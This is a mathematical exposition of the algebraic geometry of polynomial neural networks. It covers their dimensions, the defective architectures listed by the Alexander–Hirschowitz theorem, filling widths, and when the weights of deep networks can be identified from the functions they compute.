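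The same set has a geometric description. The r-th powers of linear forms make up the Veronese variety. For d_0 = 2 and r = 3, the coefficients of (ax_1 + bx_2)^3 are (a^3, 3a^2 b, 3ab^2, b^3). If we ignore the overall scale, these points trace a twisted curve in three-dimensional space. A single hidden neuron gives a point on the curve. Two hidden neurons give a point on the line through two points of the curve, and such lines sweep out a three-dimensional region. With more neurons, the line becomes the plane or higher-dimensional flat space through d_1 points. These flat spaces give a secant variety of the Veronese variety, just as lines gave a secant variety of the Segre variety for Boltzmann machines. Massarenti and Mella point out that this secant variety is exactly the neurovariety of (d_0, d_1, 1).

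In this picture, each of the d_1 points has d_0 − 1 degrees of freedom, the position in the flat space has d_1 − 1, and the overall scale has 1, for a total of d_0 d_1. Counting weights gives the same number, because there are d_0 d_1 + d_1 weights and the rescalings remove d_1 degrees of freedom.

### Squares and symmetric matrices

For r = 2, linear algebra settles everything. Write f(x) = x^T A x with a symmetric matrix A, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the outgoing weights. Then

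A = W_1^T D W_1,

so A has rank at most d_1. Conversely, the spectral theorem writes every real symmetric matrix of rank at most d_1 in this form. The function space is therefore equal to the neurovariety, and its equations are that all minors of A of size d_1 + 1 vanish. The architecture is filling exactly when d_1 ≥ d_0.

For d_1 ≤ d_0 the dimension is

d_0 d_1 − d_1(d_1 − 1)/2.

The subtracted term comes from the matrices T with T^T D T = D. Replacing W_1 by TW_1 leaves A unchanged, and for generic weights these matrices form a family of dimension d_1(d_1 − 1)/2. For two hidden neurons, this family is the rotation that makes (3,2,1) defective. The architecture (10,5,1) has expected dimension 50 and true dimension 40. Every hidden width from 2 to d_0 − 1 gives a defective architecture.

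### The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem

For higher powers, defects almost disappear. Alexander and Hirschowitz proved that the neurovariety of (d_0, d_1, 1) has dimension

min{ d_0 d_1, binom(d_0 + r − 1, r) }

for all r ≥ 2, apart from the following cases.

| r | d_0 | d_1 | Expected dimension | True dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or more | 2 to d_0 − 1 | min{d_0 d_1, d_0(d_0 + 1)/2} | d_0 d_1 − d_1(d_1 − 1)/2 |
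| 3 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 34 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 35 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 | 70 | 69 |

The last exceptional width is 14, as Massarenti and Mella state. Kileel and colleagues print 15 by mistake. The theorem concerns complex weights, but the dimension is the same for real weights, because a non-zero polynomial in the weights cannot be zero at every real point.

The theorem also gives the smallest filling width for r ≥ 3, which is binom(d_0 + r − 1, r)/d_0, rounded up, except that the four cases with r = 3 or 4 in the table need one more neuron. With ten inputs and r = 3, there are 220 coefficients, so the smallest filling width is 220/10 = 22.

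### What causes an exception

The derivative of f with respect to the j-th weight entering neuron i is r w_i ℓ_i^(r−1) x_j. The derivative with respect to w_i is ℓ_i^r, which is a linear combination of the products ℓ_i^(r−1) x_j. The Jacobian rank is therefore the dimension of the span of the d_0 d_1 products ℓ_i^(r−1) x_j.

If these products do not span the ambient space, their coefficients all satisfy some linear equation. Every linear equation on polynomials of degree r corresponds to a polynomial h of the same degree. The equation holds for all the products that belong to neuron i exactly when every partial derivative of h vanishes at the point a_i. Brambilla and Ottaviani, in *On the Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem*, note that mathematicians usually credit this correspondence to Emanuel Lasker, who is better known as a world chess champion. For generic weights,

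dim V = (dimension of the ambient space) − (number of linearly independent h of degree r whose partial derivatives all vanish at a_1, ..., a_(d_1)).

Each point imposes d_0 linear conditions on h. The theorem is about interpolation and lists the cases in which the conditions at generic points have more linear dependencies than the count requires.

The architecture (3,5,1) with r = 4 has 20 weights and 5 rescalings, so 15 effective parameters. A homogeneous polynomial of degree 4 in three variables also has 15 coefficients, so the architecture looks as if it should just fill the space. In the interpolation problem, five points impose 15 conditions on the 15 coefficients of h, so we would expect only h = 0 to meet them.

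But a quadratic form q in three variables has six coefficients, so some non-zero q vanishes at all five points. The partial derivatives of q^2 are 2q times those of q, and they vanish wherever q does. So h = q^2 meets all 15 conditions, and the dimension is at most 14.

There is no other solution, up to scale. In the projective plane, h = 0 is a curve of degree 4 and q = 0 is a conic. By Bézout's theorem, two such curves with no common part meet in at most 8 points, counted with multiplicity. The five points where the derivatives of h vanish each count at least twice, for a total of at least 10. So the conic is part of the curve, and h = q q' for another quadratic form q'. This q' must vanish at the same five points, so it is a multiple of q. The dimension is therefore exactly 15 − 1 = 14.

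Because the image is one dimension smaller than expected, the fibre has dimension 20 − 14 = 6, one more than the rescalings account for. In the extra direction, the five points a_1, ..., a_5 move together along the conic q = 0, and the outgoing weights adjust to keep the function the same.

The network's functions also satisfy an explicit equation. It comes from a 6 by 6 matrix whose rows and columns are labeled by the six monomials of degree 2, with the tensor entry for the monomial mm' in row m and column m'. For a fourth power of a linear form, this matrix has rank one. With five hidden neurons, its rank is therefore at most 5, so its determinant, which has degree 6 in the coefficients, is zero. Alfred Clebsch found this equation in 1861. For the polynomial (x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2)^2 the determinant is 20/729, so no (3,5,1) network with r = 4 computes this polynomial or comes arbitrarily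 close to it.

The exceptions (4,9,1) and (5,14,1) arise in the same way. A quadratic form in four variables has 10 coefficients and can vanish at 9 generic points; in five variables it has 15 and can vanish at 14. With six inputs, a quadratic form can vanish at 20 generic points, but these points impose only 120 conditions on the 126 coefficients of h. The expected number of independent solutions is therefore six, and q^2 is one of them, so there is no defect.

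A cubic cannot be a square, so (5,7,1) with r = 3 needs a different construction. Seven generic points in four-dimensional projective space lie on a curve that, in suitable coordinates, consists of the points (1, t, t^2, t^3, t^4). Let h be the determinant of the matrix with rows (x_1, x_2, x_3), (x_2, x_3, x_4) and (x_3, x_4, x_5). This matrix has rank one on the curve, so its 2 by 2 minors vanish there. The partial derivatives of h are combinations of these minors, so they vanish there too. Thus h is a non-zero solution, although one would expect none from 35 conditions on 35 coefficients.

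In each of these cases, the derivatives of h vanish along a whole curve or surface through the points. Alessandro Terracini proved that this happens whenever a defect occurs, so mathematicians know where to look for exceptions.

### Why the proof took so long

All the exceptions were known long before the theorem was proved. Brambilla and Ottaviani recount that Herbert Richmond listed them without finding a general method, Francesco Palatini stated the full theorem as a plausible conjecture, and Jacob Bronowski published a faulty proof in 1931.

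A proof that there are no further exceptions must show that the conditions are independent for infinitely many pairs (d_0, r). For each pair, it only needs to check the one or two widths next to binom(d_0 + r − 1, r)/d_0, because independent conditions stay independent when points are removed, and if only h = 0 meets the conditions, this stays true when points are added. As with the Jacobian rank, one good choice of points is enough for each width.

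Terracini used induction. He placed some of the points on a hyperplane H, which splits the problem into two smaller ones. The first concerns the restriction of h to H, which has one fewer variable. The second concerns the polynomials that vanish on H, each of which is the linear form defining H times a polynomial of degree r − 1. If both smaller problems have only the zero solution, so does the original.

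The conditions cannot always be split to match the coefficients of both parts. With d_0 = 4, r = 6 and 21 points, h has 84 coefficients and the points impose 84 conditions. The first part, the restriction to H, has 28 coefficients, and the second, a polynomial of degree 5, has 56. A point on H imposes three conditions on the first part and one on the second, while a point off H imposes four on the second. Matching the 28 coefficients exactly would take 28/3 points on H. With nine points on H, the first part has 27 conditions, one too few, and the second has 57, one too many.

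Alexander and Hirschowitz solved this with a limiting argument called the differential Horace method. They let one point off H approach it, and in the limit that point contributes one condition to the first part and three to the second. The totals are then 27 + 1 = 28 and 9 + 44 + 3 = 56, where the 44 comes from the eleven points that stay off H.

Cubics need a separate proof because the second part of the problem then consists of quadratic forms, which are defective. Brambilla and Ottaviani found a shorter proof for cubics that places the points on subspaces three dimensions smaller than the whole space. Some starting cases of the induction still rest on individual calculations. For (6,21,1) with r = 4, the Jacobian rank is 126, which can be checked by computer. *A Combinatorial Approach to Alexander-Hirschowitz's Theorem Based on Toric Degenerations* (2009) gives an independent proof for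 networks with four inputs.

### Several outputs

With d_2 outputs, output k computes w_k1 ℓ_1^r + ... + w_k(d_1) ℓ_(d_1)^r. Each output has its own weights, but all outputs share the linear forms. Stacking the outputs' symmetric tensors gives a single tensor that has one extra index for the output and is symmetric in the other r indices. Kileel and colleagues describe the function space as the set of these partially symmetric tensors of rank at most d_1. Each rank-one term is the vector of one hidden unit's outgoing weights times the r-th power of that unit's linear form.

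Complete lists of exceptions are rare, and Brambilla and Ottaviani count the Veronese varieties among the few classes for which mathematicians know the dimension of every secant variety. For networks with several outputs, Kubjas and colleagues instead describe particular families in full.

If there is only one hidden neuron, every output is a multiple of the same power of a linear form. The function space then equals the neurovariety. Its equations are the 2 by 2 minors of the matrices obtained by rearranging the stacked tensor, and its dimension is d_0 + d_2 − 1.

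At the other extreme, suppose that d_1 is at least binom(d_0 + r − 1, r), the number of coefficients of one output. For generic first-layer weights, the powers ℓ_i^r span all homogeneous polynomials of degree r, so suitable outgoing weights produce any outputs in the ambient space, and the function space is the whole ambient space. For example, when the architecture is (2,3,d_2) and r = 2, the hidden units can compute x_1^2, (x_1 + x_2)^2 and x_2^2, which span all quadratic forms in x_1 and x_2.

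Between these extremes, the equations quickly get complicated. For (2,2,d_2) with r = 2, they are the 3 by 3 minors of the table with one row of three coefficients for each output, and the dimension is 2d_2 + 2. For (3,2,3) with r = 2, 94 polynomials are needed. One condition is that the three quadratic forms depend on the same two linear combinations of the inputs, which leaves 11 dimensions. Two come from choosing the pair of combinations, up to a change of basis, and nine from the coefficients of three quadratics in two variables. The three quadratics must also satisfy the determinant condition of (2,2,3), which reduces the dimension to 10.

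Two outputs are also enough to show a difference between what the network computes and what the neurovariety contains. With r = 2 and as many hidden neurons as inputs, two outputs with matrices A_1 and A_2 require

A_1 = W_1^T D_1 W_1 and A_2 = W_1^T D_2 W_1

for the same W_1. Kubjas and colleagues conclude that some pairs are out of reach because symmetric matrices do not commute in general. The conclusion is right, but commuting is the test for a common orthogonal W_1, and here W_1 can be any matrix. If A_1 is invertible, the correct test is that A_1^(−1) A_2 = W_1^(−1) D_1^(−1) D_2 W_1 must be diagonalisable with real eigenvalues. For the pair x_1^2 − x_2^2 and x_1 x_2, the eigenvalues are i/2 and −i/2, so (2,2,2) cannot compute it. The same holds for all nearby pairs, although the architecture is filling.

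For (2,2,2), Kubjas and colleagues give an explicit inequality. Let M_ij be the determinant of columns i and j of the 2 by 3 coefficient table. The network's functions satisfy

M_13^2 ≥ M_12 M_23.

This inequality describes the functions that the network can compute or approach arbitrarily closely. The pair x_1^2 and x_1 x_2 satisfies it, but the network cannot compute this pair, because x_1^2 is the only square, up to scale, among the linear combinations of the two polynomials. Every function that the network can compute either satisfies the strict inequality or has two proportional outputs.

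In 21 of the 27 small architectures that Kubjas and colleagues checked for r = 2, the function space equals the neurovariety. The other six all have at least two hidden neurons and at least two outputs.

### Cubics that a filling architecture cannot compute

For higher powers, the gap already appears with a single output. The architecture (2,2,1) with r = 3 has four effective parameters, and cubics in two variables have four coefficients. By the Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem the architecture is filling. But every function it computes has the form u^3 + v^3, because real numbers have real cube roots and the outgoing weights can therefore move inside the powers. This factors as

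u^3 + v^3 = (u + v)(u^2 − uv + v^2).

If u and v are not proportional, the second factor is zero only at the origin, so it has no real linear factors. The network therefore cannot represent a cubic with three different real linear factors, such as x_1 x_2 (x_1 + x_2), or any cubic close enough to it. Geometrically, lines through two real points of the curve miss some real points of the space. If the two points may be complex, the lines reach almost every point. The neurovariety is the same in both cases.

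The cubic x_1^2 x_2 lies on the boundary. It is the limit of

((x_1 + εx_2)^3 − x_1^3) / (3ε)

as ε goes to 0, so two hidden neurons come arbitrarily close to it. They never compute it, and the outgoing weights grow without bound along the way.

A third neuron closes both gaps. If a cubic is a product of three different real linear factors, we can rescale two of them to a and b so that the third is a + b, up to a constant. Then

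3ab(a + b) = (a + b)^3 − a^3 − b^3,

which is a sum of three cubes. For the boundary case, 6x_1^2 x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)^3 − (x_1 − x_2)^3 − 2x_2^3. So (2,3,1) computes every cubic in two variables exactly.

Kileel and colleagues state that (d_0, d_1, 1) is filling if and only if every symmetric tensor has rank at most d_1. Under their definition of filling, which refers to the neurovariety, (2,2,1) with r = 3 is a counterexample. The statement is correct if "filling" means that the function space itself is the whole ambient space.

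Kubjas and colleagues collected known results on how far apart the two widths can be for one output.

| Inputs d_0 | r | Smallest filling width | Smallest width that comes arbitrarily close to every polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 to 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

### Doubling the hidden widths

Kileel and colleagues proved that doubling every hidden width of a filling architecture makes its function space equal to the whole ambient space. The theorem holds for any number of hidden layers and outputs.

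The proof is short. The function space of a filling architecture has positive volume, and since polynomial equations and inequalities describe it, it contains a small ball. Let c be the centre of the ball, and let p be any function in the ambient space. For small enough ε > 0, the function c + εp also lies in the ball, so the original network computes both c + εp and c. Now

p = (1/ε)(c + εp) − (1/ε)c.

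We can compute p with two copies of the network that share inputs and outputs but have no connections between their hidden neurons. The first copy has the weights for c + εp and the second has the weights for c. We multiply the last-layer weights by 1/ε in the first copy and by −1/ε in the second, so the combined network computes (c + εp)/ε − c/ε = p. Its hidden layers are twice as wide as the original network's.

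For (2,2,1) with r = 3, the theorem guarantees that four hidden neurons can compute every cubic, but three are enough. The construction also does not limit the size of the weights. If the ball is small compared with p, the factor 1/ε is large.

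## Proofs for deep polynomial networks

From the second hidden layer on, the neurons of a deep network raise nonlinear polynomials to the power r, and these polynomials share the weights of the earlier layers. Alexander and Hirschowitz completed the list of defective architectures of the form (d_0, d_1, 1), but no complete list is known for deep networks. The known theorems show that defects disappear once r is large enough relative to the widths.

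Kileel and colleagues announced the first result of this kind in 2019. For fixed widths and high enough r, the dimension is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. Their introduction presents this formula as proved, but the proof depends on a fact about powers of polynomials that they left as a conjecture. Finkel and colleagues proved the conjecture and completed the argument for all architectures whose widths, apart from the last, are at least 2. They define the activation degree threshold of an architecture as the smallest number above which every r gives the expected dimension. The architecture (3,2,1), for example, has threshold 2, because it is defective for r = 2 but not for any higher r.

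### Large powers are linearly independent

The conjecture concerns k polynomials, no two of which are proportional. If r is large enough, their r-th powers should be linearly independent. For small r this can fail, as the identity behind the Pythagorean triples shows:

(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 = (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2 + (2x_1 x_2)^2.

It also fails whenever k > r + 1, because the r-th powers of linear forms in two variables lie in a space of dimension r + 1.

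D. J. Newman and M. Slater settled the question for polynomials in one variable in 1979, in a paper on number theory. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the condition as r > k(k − 2). They point out that for k = 3 the result is a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof uses the Wronskian of s − 1 functions, which is the determinant whose first row contains the functions and whose later rows contain their successive derivatives, up to order s − 2. If the functions are linearly dependent, their Wronskian is zero. The converse fails for some differentiable functions, as Bostan and Dumas (2013) note in *Wronskians and linear independence*, but it holds for polynomials with real or complex coefficients.

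Suppose that some of the powers are dependent, and take a relation with as few terms as possible. Complex numbers have r-th roots, so the coefficients can move inside the powers:

p_1^r + ... + p_s^r = 0, with 3 ≤ s ≤ k.

Divide out any factor common to all the p_i. Let D be the Wronskian of the first s − 1 powers. D is not zero, because a linear dependency among these powers would be a shorter relation. Leaving out a different power changes at most the sign of D, since each power is minus the sum of the others.

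Now count the roots of D. If p_i has a root of order e at some point, then p_i^r and its derivatives up to order s − 2 have a root of order at least e(r − s + 2) there. At every point at least one of the p_i is non-zero, and we can leave that one out of the Wronskian. So D has at least

(r − s + 2)(deg p_1 + ... + deg p_s)

roots, counting multiplicity. On the other hand, leave out the polynomial with the highest degree m, and let S be the sum of the other degrees. The derivatives lower the degree, so D has degree less than rS. Therefore (r − s + 2)(m + S) < rS, which simplifies to (r − s + 2)m < (s − 2)S. Since S ≤ (s − 1)m, it follows that r < s(s − 2). For r above k(k − 2), no relation can exist.

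When the polynomials have several variables, Finkel and colleagues restrict them to a generic line. The restrictions are still pairwise non-proportional, and any relation between powers of the original polynomials would also hold between the same powers of the restrictions. The bound therefore does not depend on the number of variables, although the conjecture allowed it to.

Their own bound, r > 6(k − 1)^2 − 6(k − 1) + 1, is weaker than r > k(k − 2) because they start from a version of the theorem for rational functions. For six polynomials, their bound requires r > 121, while the sharper one requires r > 24. Crăciun's *Linear independence of powers for polynomials* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the cube of k, but for six relatively prime polynomials in one variable it requires only r > 60.

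### Removing one layer at a time

Linear independence determines the fibres of a deep network. Let W be generic weights and let V be any other weights that compute the same function. Write m for the width of the last hidden layer. Let p_1, ..., p_m be the polynomials that the neurons of this layer receive under W, and q_1, ..., q_m those they receive under V. The first output gives the equation

w_1 p_1^r + ... + w_m p_m^r = v_1 q_1^r + ... + v_m q_m^r.

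For generic W, all the w_i are non-zero and no two of the p_i are proportional. If r exceeds the bound for 2m polynomials, a term can cancel only against terms whose polynomials are proportional to its own. No other p_i can cancel w_1 p_1^r, so one of the q_j must be a multiple of p_1. The same holds for every p_i, and no q_j can be a multiple of two of them. Since there are equally many p_i and q_j, they match up in pairs.

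The last hidden layer under V is therefore the same as the one under W, up to reordering and rescaling its neurons. If q_j = λp_i, then the outgoing weights of the two neurons differ by the factor λ^(−r), which is the unavoidable rescaling. We can undo these changes and remove the last weight matrix. The p_i are then the outputs of a network with one fewer layer, and we repeat the argument until only W_1 remains.

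The generic fibre thus contains nothing except rescalings and permutations. Its dimension is the number of hidden neurons, and the network is globally identifiable. If D is the largest hidden width, the argument involves at most 2D polynomials at a time. Finkel and colleagues obtain the condition

r > 6m^2 − 6m + 1 with m = 2D − 1,

which grows with the square of the width. The sharper form of the lemma improves it to r > 4D(D − 1), which is still quadratic.

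The argument fails if a hidden layer has only one neuron, because the neurons in the next layer then all receive multiples of the same polynomial. The architecture (2,1,2,1) computes only multiples of (ax_1 + bx_2)^(r^2), which form a set of dimension 2. Its six weights and three hidden neurons give an expected dimension of 3, so the architecture is defective for every r ≥ 2.

### Equal widths

Finkel and colleagues proved that when all layers have the same width d ≥ 2, a network with L ≥ 2 layers of weights has dimension Ld^2 − (L − 1)d for every activation degree r ≥ 2. This confirms the count of 21 for (3,3,3,3). For r = 1 the dimension is only d^2, so the activation degree threshold of these networks is 1.

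The proof computes a single fibre. No non-empty fibre has a smaller dimension than the generic one, so finding a fibre whose points differ only by the unavoidable symmetries is enough to determine the dimension. When every weight matrix is the identity, the network computes x_1^R, ..., x_d^R with R = r^(L−1).

Suppose that other weights V_1, ..., V_L, possibly complex, compute the same function. This function is zero only when all inputs are zero, so every V_i is invertible, because a singular V_i would send some non-zero input to zero. Multiplying by the inverse of V_L shows that the r-th power of each polynomial entering the last hidden layer is a linear combination of x_1^R, ..., x_d^R. But a combination with two or more non-zero terms is never an r-th power. For example, ax_1^R + bx_2^R has R different linear factors over the complex numbers, while an r-th power has repeated factors.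 So each of these polynomials is a multiple of a single x_j^(R/r), and V_L is a permutation matrix with rescaled entries. The same reasoning then applies to V_(L−1) and to each earlier layer in turn.

### A worked case: (2,3,2,3)

The architecture (2,3,2,3) has 18 weights and 5 hidden neurons, which leaves 13 degrees of freedom. The three outputs are polynomials of degree r^2 in two variables and have 3(r^2 + 1) coefficients in total. For r = 2 this number is 15, and it grows with r, so the expected dimension is 13 for every r ≥ 2. The largest hidden width is 3, so m = 5 and the quadratic bound guarantees that the dimension is 13 for r > 121.

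Kileel and colleagues computed the true dimension for small r, along with those of a shorter and a longer network.

| Architecture | Weights minus hidden neurons | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,3,2) | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| (2,3,2,3) | 13 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| (2,3,2,3,4) | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

The two lowest values for (2,3,2,3) come from its first two weight matrices. These produce two polynomials of degree r in two variables, which together have 2(r + 1) coefficients, or 6, 8 and 10 for r = 2, 3 and 4. The weights in these matrices have 12 − 3 = 9 degrees of freedom, of which three have no effect on the two polynomials at r = 2 and one has no effect at r = 3. The last weight matrix adds six weights, and the rescalings of the second hidden layer remove two degrees of freedom. The dimension is therefore at most 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 for r = 2, 8 + 6 −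 2 = 12 for r = 3 and 9 + 6 − 2 = 13 for r = 4. The computed values equal these bounds.

On its own, (2,3,2) is not defective at r = 2, because it fills its ambient space and so has the expected dimension of 6. It has three fewer dimensions than effective parameters, but this loss becomes a defect only when another layer enlarges the ambient space. At r = 2, (2,3,2,3,4) has two such losses. The second comes from (2,3,4), which has 18 − 3 = 15 effective parameters but produces four quadratics in two variables, with only 12 coefficients. This leaves 22 − 3 − 3 = 16 dimensions.

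### The localization theorem

These examples suggest checking a deep network two layers at a time. If any pair of successive layers is not finitely identifiable, neither is the whole network, because the weights of that pair can vary without changing what the pair computes. Usevich and colleagues proved a converse, the localization theorem, in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*.

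For each hidden layer ℓ, let e_ℓ be the smallest of the widths d_0, ..., d_(ℓ−1). If the two-layer architecture (e_ℓ, d_ℓ, d_(ℓ+1)) is finitely identifiable for every hidden layer, the deep network is too. The degrees may differ from layer to layer. When the widths never increase up to layer L − 2, e_ℓ equals d_(ℓ−1), and the condition is necessary and sufficient. Otherwise the condition is somewhat stronger than identifiability of each pair of consecutive layers, because some pairs must be identifiable with fewer inputs than they have in the network.

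The proof goes by induction on the number of layers. The weights before hidden layer ℓ can be chosen so that the layer receives linear combinations of x_1^R, ..., x_e^R, where e = e_ℓ and R is the degree at that point, because every earlier layer has at least e neurons to carry the e powers. With y_j = x_j^R, hidden layer ℓ and the weights after it form an ordinary two-layer network in the variables y_1, ..., y_e. If this network is finitely identifiable, the only small changes to the polynomials entering layer ℓ and to the outgoing weights that leave the output unchanged are rescalings. One weight setting with this property is enough to prove it for generic weights. Any small change to the deep network that leaves its function unchanged must therefore leave the polynomials entering layer ℓ unchanged up to scale, and the induction continues with the shorter network that computes them.

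For two-layer networks, Usevich and colleagues rely on Kruskal's theorem, a classical criterion for when a tensor has only one decomposition into rank-one terms. Applied to the tensor of (d_0, d_1, d_2) with generic weights, it shows that the network is globally identifiable if

r ≥ (2d_1 − min(d_1, d_2)) / (min(d_0, d_1) − 1).

Under this condition, standard polynomial-time tensor algorithms can also recover the weights of the two-layer network.

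In (2,3,2,3), the first hidden layer belongs to the pair (2,3,2), which requires r ≥ (6 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 4. The second belongs to (2,2,3), which requires r ≥ (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. So the deep network has dimension 13 for every r ≥ 4. The calculations show a smaller dimension at r = 3, so the activation degree threshold is exactly 3. If the layers can have different degrees, fourth powers in the first hidden layer and squares in the second are enough for dimension 13.

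In the worst case, the numerator is 2d_1 − 1 and the denominator is 1. This gives a bound that depends on a single width:

r ≥ 2d_i − 1 for every hidden layer i,

as long as all widths except the last are at least 2. The bound is linear, whereas the bound from the peeling argument is quadratic. For (2,3,2,3) it requires r ≥ 5, one more than the condition on pairs.

### Shrinking layers, bottlenecks and biases

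If d_0 ≥ d_1 ≥ ... ≥ d_(L−1) ≥ 2 and there are at least two outputs, the fraction in the condition on pairs is at most 2 for every hidden layer. Squares are then enough, which settles a conjecture that Finkel and colleagues had listed as open. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs r ≥ 3, and squares can fail there, as they do for widths (3,2,1).

Some networks narrow and then widen, such as autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a small middle layer. These networks need higher degrees only in the widening half. If the narrowest layer has width b ≥ 2, each later hidden layer needs r_ℓ ≥ d_ℓ/(b − 1). For example, the architecture (10,5,3,5,10) is finitely identifiable with squares in its first two hidden layers and cubes in the third. In a finitely identifiable network, a hidden layer that squares its inputs can't be wider than d(d + 1)/2,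 where d is the width of the layer before it, because the squares would then be linearly dependent.

Most theorems about polynomial networks leave out biases. Usevich and colleagues include them with a standard trick that adds a constant input equal to 1 and carries it through each hidden layer in an extra neuron. A network with biases and widths (d_0, ..., d_L) becomes a bias-free network of widths (d_0 + 1, ..., d_(L−1) + 1, d_L). The new weight matrices contain fixed zeros and ones, so they are not generic and the theorems above do not apply directly. A separate argument shows that finite identifiability of the pairs carries over to the network with biases.

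The linear bound then becomes r ≥ 2d_i + 1. The finer condition on pairs becomes

r_ℓ ≥ (2(d_ℓ + 1) − min(d_ℓ + 1, d_(ℓ+1))) / min(d_ℓ, e_ℓ).

With biases, (2,3,2,3) needs only r ≥ 3 to be finitely identifiable. It is not finitely identifiable at r = 2 because the part (2,3,2) has 14 effective parameters but only 12 output coefficients. Biases lower the required degree here because they add more output coefficients than parameters. They also allow hidden layers with a single neuron, since a bias can keep the polynomials the next layer receives from being proportional.

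### A proof through the differential

Massarenti and Mella gave a second proof of the linear bound that finds all the directions in weight space that leave the function unchanged to first order. Let F_i be the polynomial that neuron i of hidden layer h receives, and let A_0 be the space of linear forms in the inputs. They define spaces of polynomials layer by layer,

A_h = F_1^(r−1) A_(h−1) + ... + F_s^(r−1) A_(h−1), where s = d_h.

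Every small change in the weights changes F_i by an element of A_(h−1). The key lemma is that, for generic weights and r ≥ 2d_i − 1, the sum is direct, meaning that such a sum is zero only if every term is zero.

An output of the network is a sum of terms w_i F_i^r over the last hidden layer. If a nudge changes w_i by w_i' and F_i by F_i', the output changes by the sum of the terms

F_i^(r−1) (w_i' F_i + r w_i F_i').

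If the total change is zero, the lemma implies that every bracket is zero. So F_i' = λ_i F_i and w_i' = −rλ_i w_i, which is a rescaling of neuron i. After subtracting this rescaling, the F_i do not change, so the same step applies to the previous layer. Repeating it for each earlier layer leaves only rescalings.

Checking one weight setting is enough to prove the lemma. Massarenti and Mella choose weights for which every F_i is a combination of x_1^R and x_2^R. The lemma then reduces to showing that 2s products are linearly independent in the space of degree-r polynomials in two variables. That space has dimension r + 1, so independence requires r + 1 ≥ 2s, which gives the bound r ≥ 2s − 1.

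Their convention ignores the scale of each output, so the dimension of (2,3,2,3) for r ≥ 5 is 10 instead of 13, one less for each of the three outputs. The 10 in the table above is instead the full dimension at r = 2.

### How low the degree can go

The linear bound is not always necessary. The architecture (2,3,2,1) with fourth powers and then cubes has the expected dimension, although the linear bound requires r_1 ≥ 5. The condition on pairs covers this case. With cubes in both layers, the dimension is one less than expected. Massarenti and Mella explain this using families of planes that contain the same line. Counting coefficients gives the same result, because the first two weight matrices have 9 effective parameters but the two cubics they produce have only 8 coefficients.

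The same count shows that no bound much lower than linear can hold for all architectures. In (2, s, 2, 1), the first two weight matrices have 3s effective parameters and produce 2(r + 1) coefficients, so the network is defective whenever r < (3s − 2)/2, provided that the final output has enough coefficients. Massarenti and Mella conclude that any best general condition of the form r ≥ c·d_i plus a constant has c between 3/2 and 2. If layers of width one are allowed, the linear bound is exact, because (2, s, 1, 1) is defective for every r ≤ 2s − 2.

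Defects from this cause can be large. With cubes in both hidden layers, (4,16,10,1) has 234 weights and 26 hidden neurons. Its expected dimension is 234 − 26 = 208, since a ninth-degree polynomial in four variables has more coefficients than that (220). But the ten cubics that enter the second hidden layer have 10 × 20 = 200 coefficients, and Massarenti and Mella found that the true dimension is 200.

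### Finite and global identifiability

The localization theorem guarantees only that finitely many weight settings, apart from rescalings and permutations, produce the same generic function. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is always just one under the theorem's conditions. They also show that this cannot hold for every function, even when each pair of layers on its own has unique weights. With squares, the architecture (2,2,2,2) can compute

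(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 and (x_1^2 − x_2^2)^2

in two ways. The polynomials entering its second hidden layer can be x_1^2 + x_2^2 and x_1^2 − x_2^2, or x_1^2 + x_2^2 and 2x_1 x_2. The Pythagorean identity turns one pair of squares into the other.

Massarenti and Mella proved global identifiability under the linear bound for networks with at least two outputs. Each output is a linear combination of the same powers p_1^r, ..., p_m^r, so it lies in the space they span. The dimension theorem implies that a generic first output lies in only finitely many spaces of this form. A generic second output from the true space lies in none of the others, so the two outputs determine the space. For r ≥ 2m − 1, the space determines the polynomials p_i up to order and scale, and the same argument then applies to the layer below.

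For (2,3,2,3), this proves global identifiability when r ≥ 5 but only finite identifiability when r = 4. The argument needs a second output to rule out the other spaces, so for a deep network with one output, only the quadratic bound from the peeling argument guarantees that the weights are unique.

### General polynomial activations

Only pure powers have rescaling symmetries. Let σ(z) = a_1 z + ... + a_r z^r with a_r and a_(r−1) non-zero. If σ(λz) = μσ(z) for all z, comparing the two highest terms gives μ = λ^r and μ = λ^(r−1), so λ = 1. For a generic polynomial activation, only the permutations remain, so the natural guess for the dimension is the full number of weights. For (2,3,2,3), this is 18 instead of 13.

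*Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations 2026) proves that for generic activations of sufficiently high degree, each generic function comes from only finitely many weight settings. The dimension therefore equals the number of weights. The theorem does not determine exactly which weights are generic or which settings share a function.

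Kohn and colleagues took up both questions in August 2026. Their answer rests on a conjecture that replaces the power in Newman and Slater's theorem with a generic polynomial σ. They conjecture that for each k there is a degree of σ beyond which σ(p_1), ..., σ(p_k) are linearly independent for all distinct, non-constant polynomials p_i. Pure powers do not have this property, since p and 2p have proportional powers. Quadratic activations don't have it either, since σ(z) = az^2 + bz takes the same values at p and −b/a − p. For two polynomials, Kohn and colleagues proved the conjecture for all degrees r ≥ 3. In a network without biases, all the p_i are zero at the origin, which rules out the pair p and −b/a − p, so r ≥ 2 is enough for two polynomials.

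If the conjecture holds, the peeling argument works for every weight setting. The weights are then identifiable exactly when they do not form a subnetwork. They form a subnetwork if some neuron has all-zero incoming weights, all-zero outgoing weights, or the same incoming weights as another neuron in its layer. In each case, a smaller network computes the same function.

For more than two polynomials, Kohn and colleagues could prove the conjecture only with a bound that grows with the degree of the p_i. For polynomials of degree at most m that are zero at the origin, they need

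r ≥ (k/2)(3km + k − m + 1).

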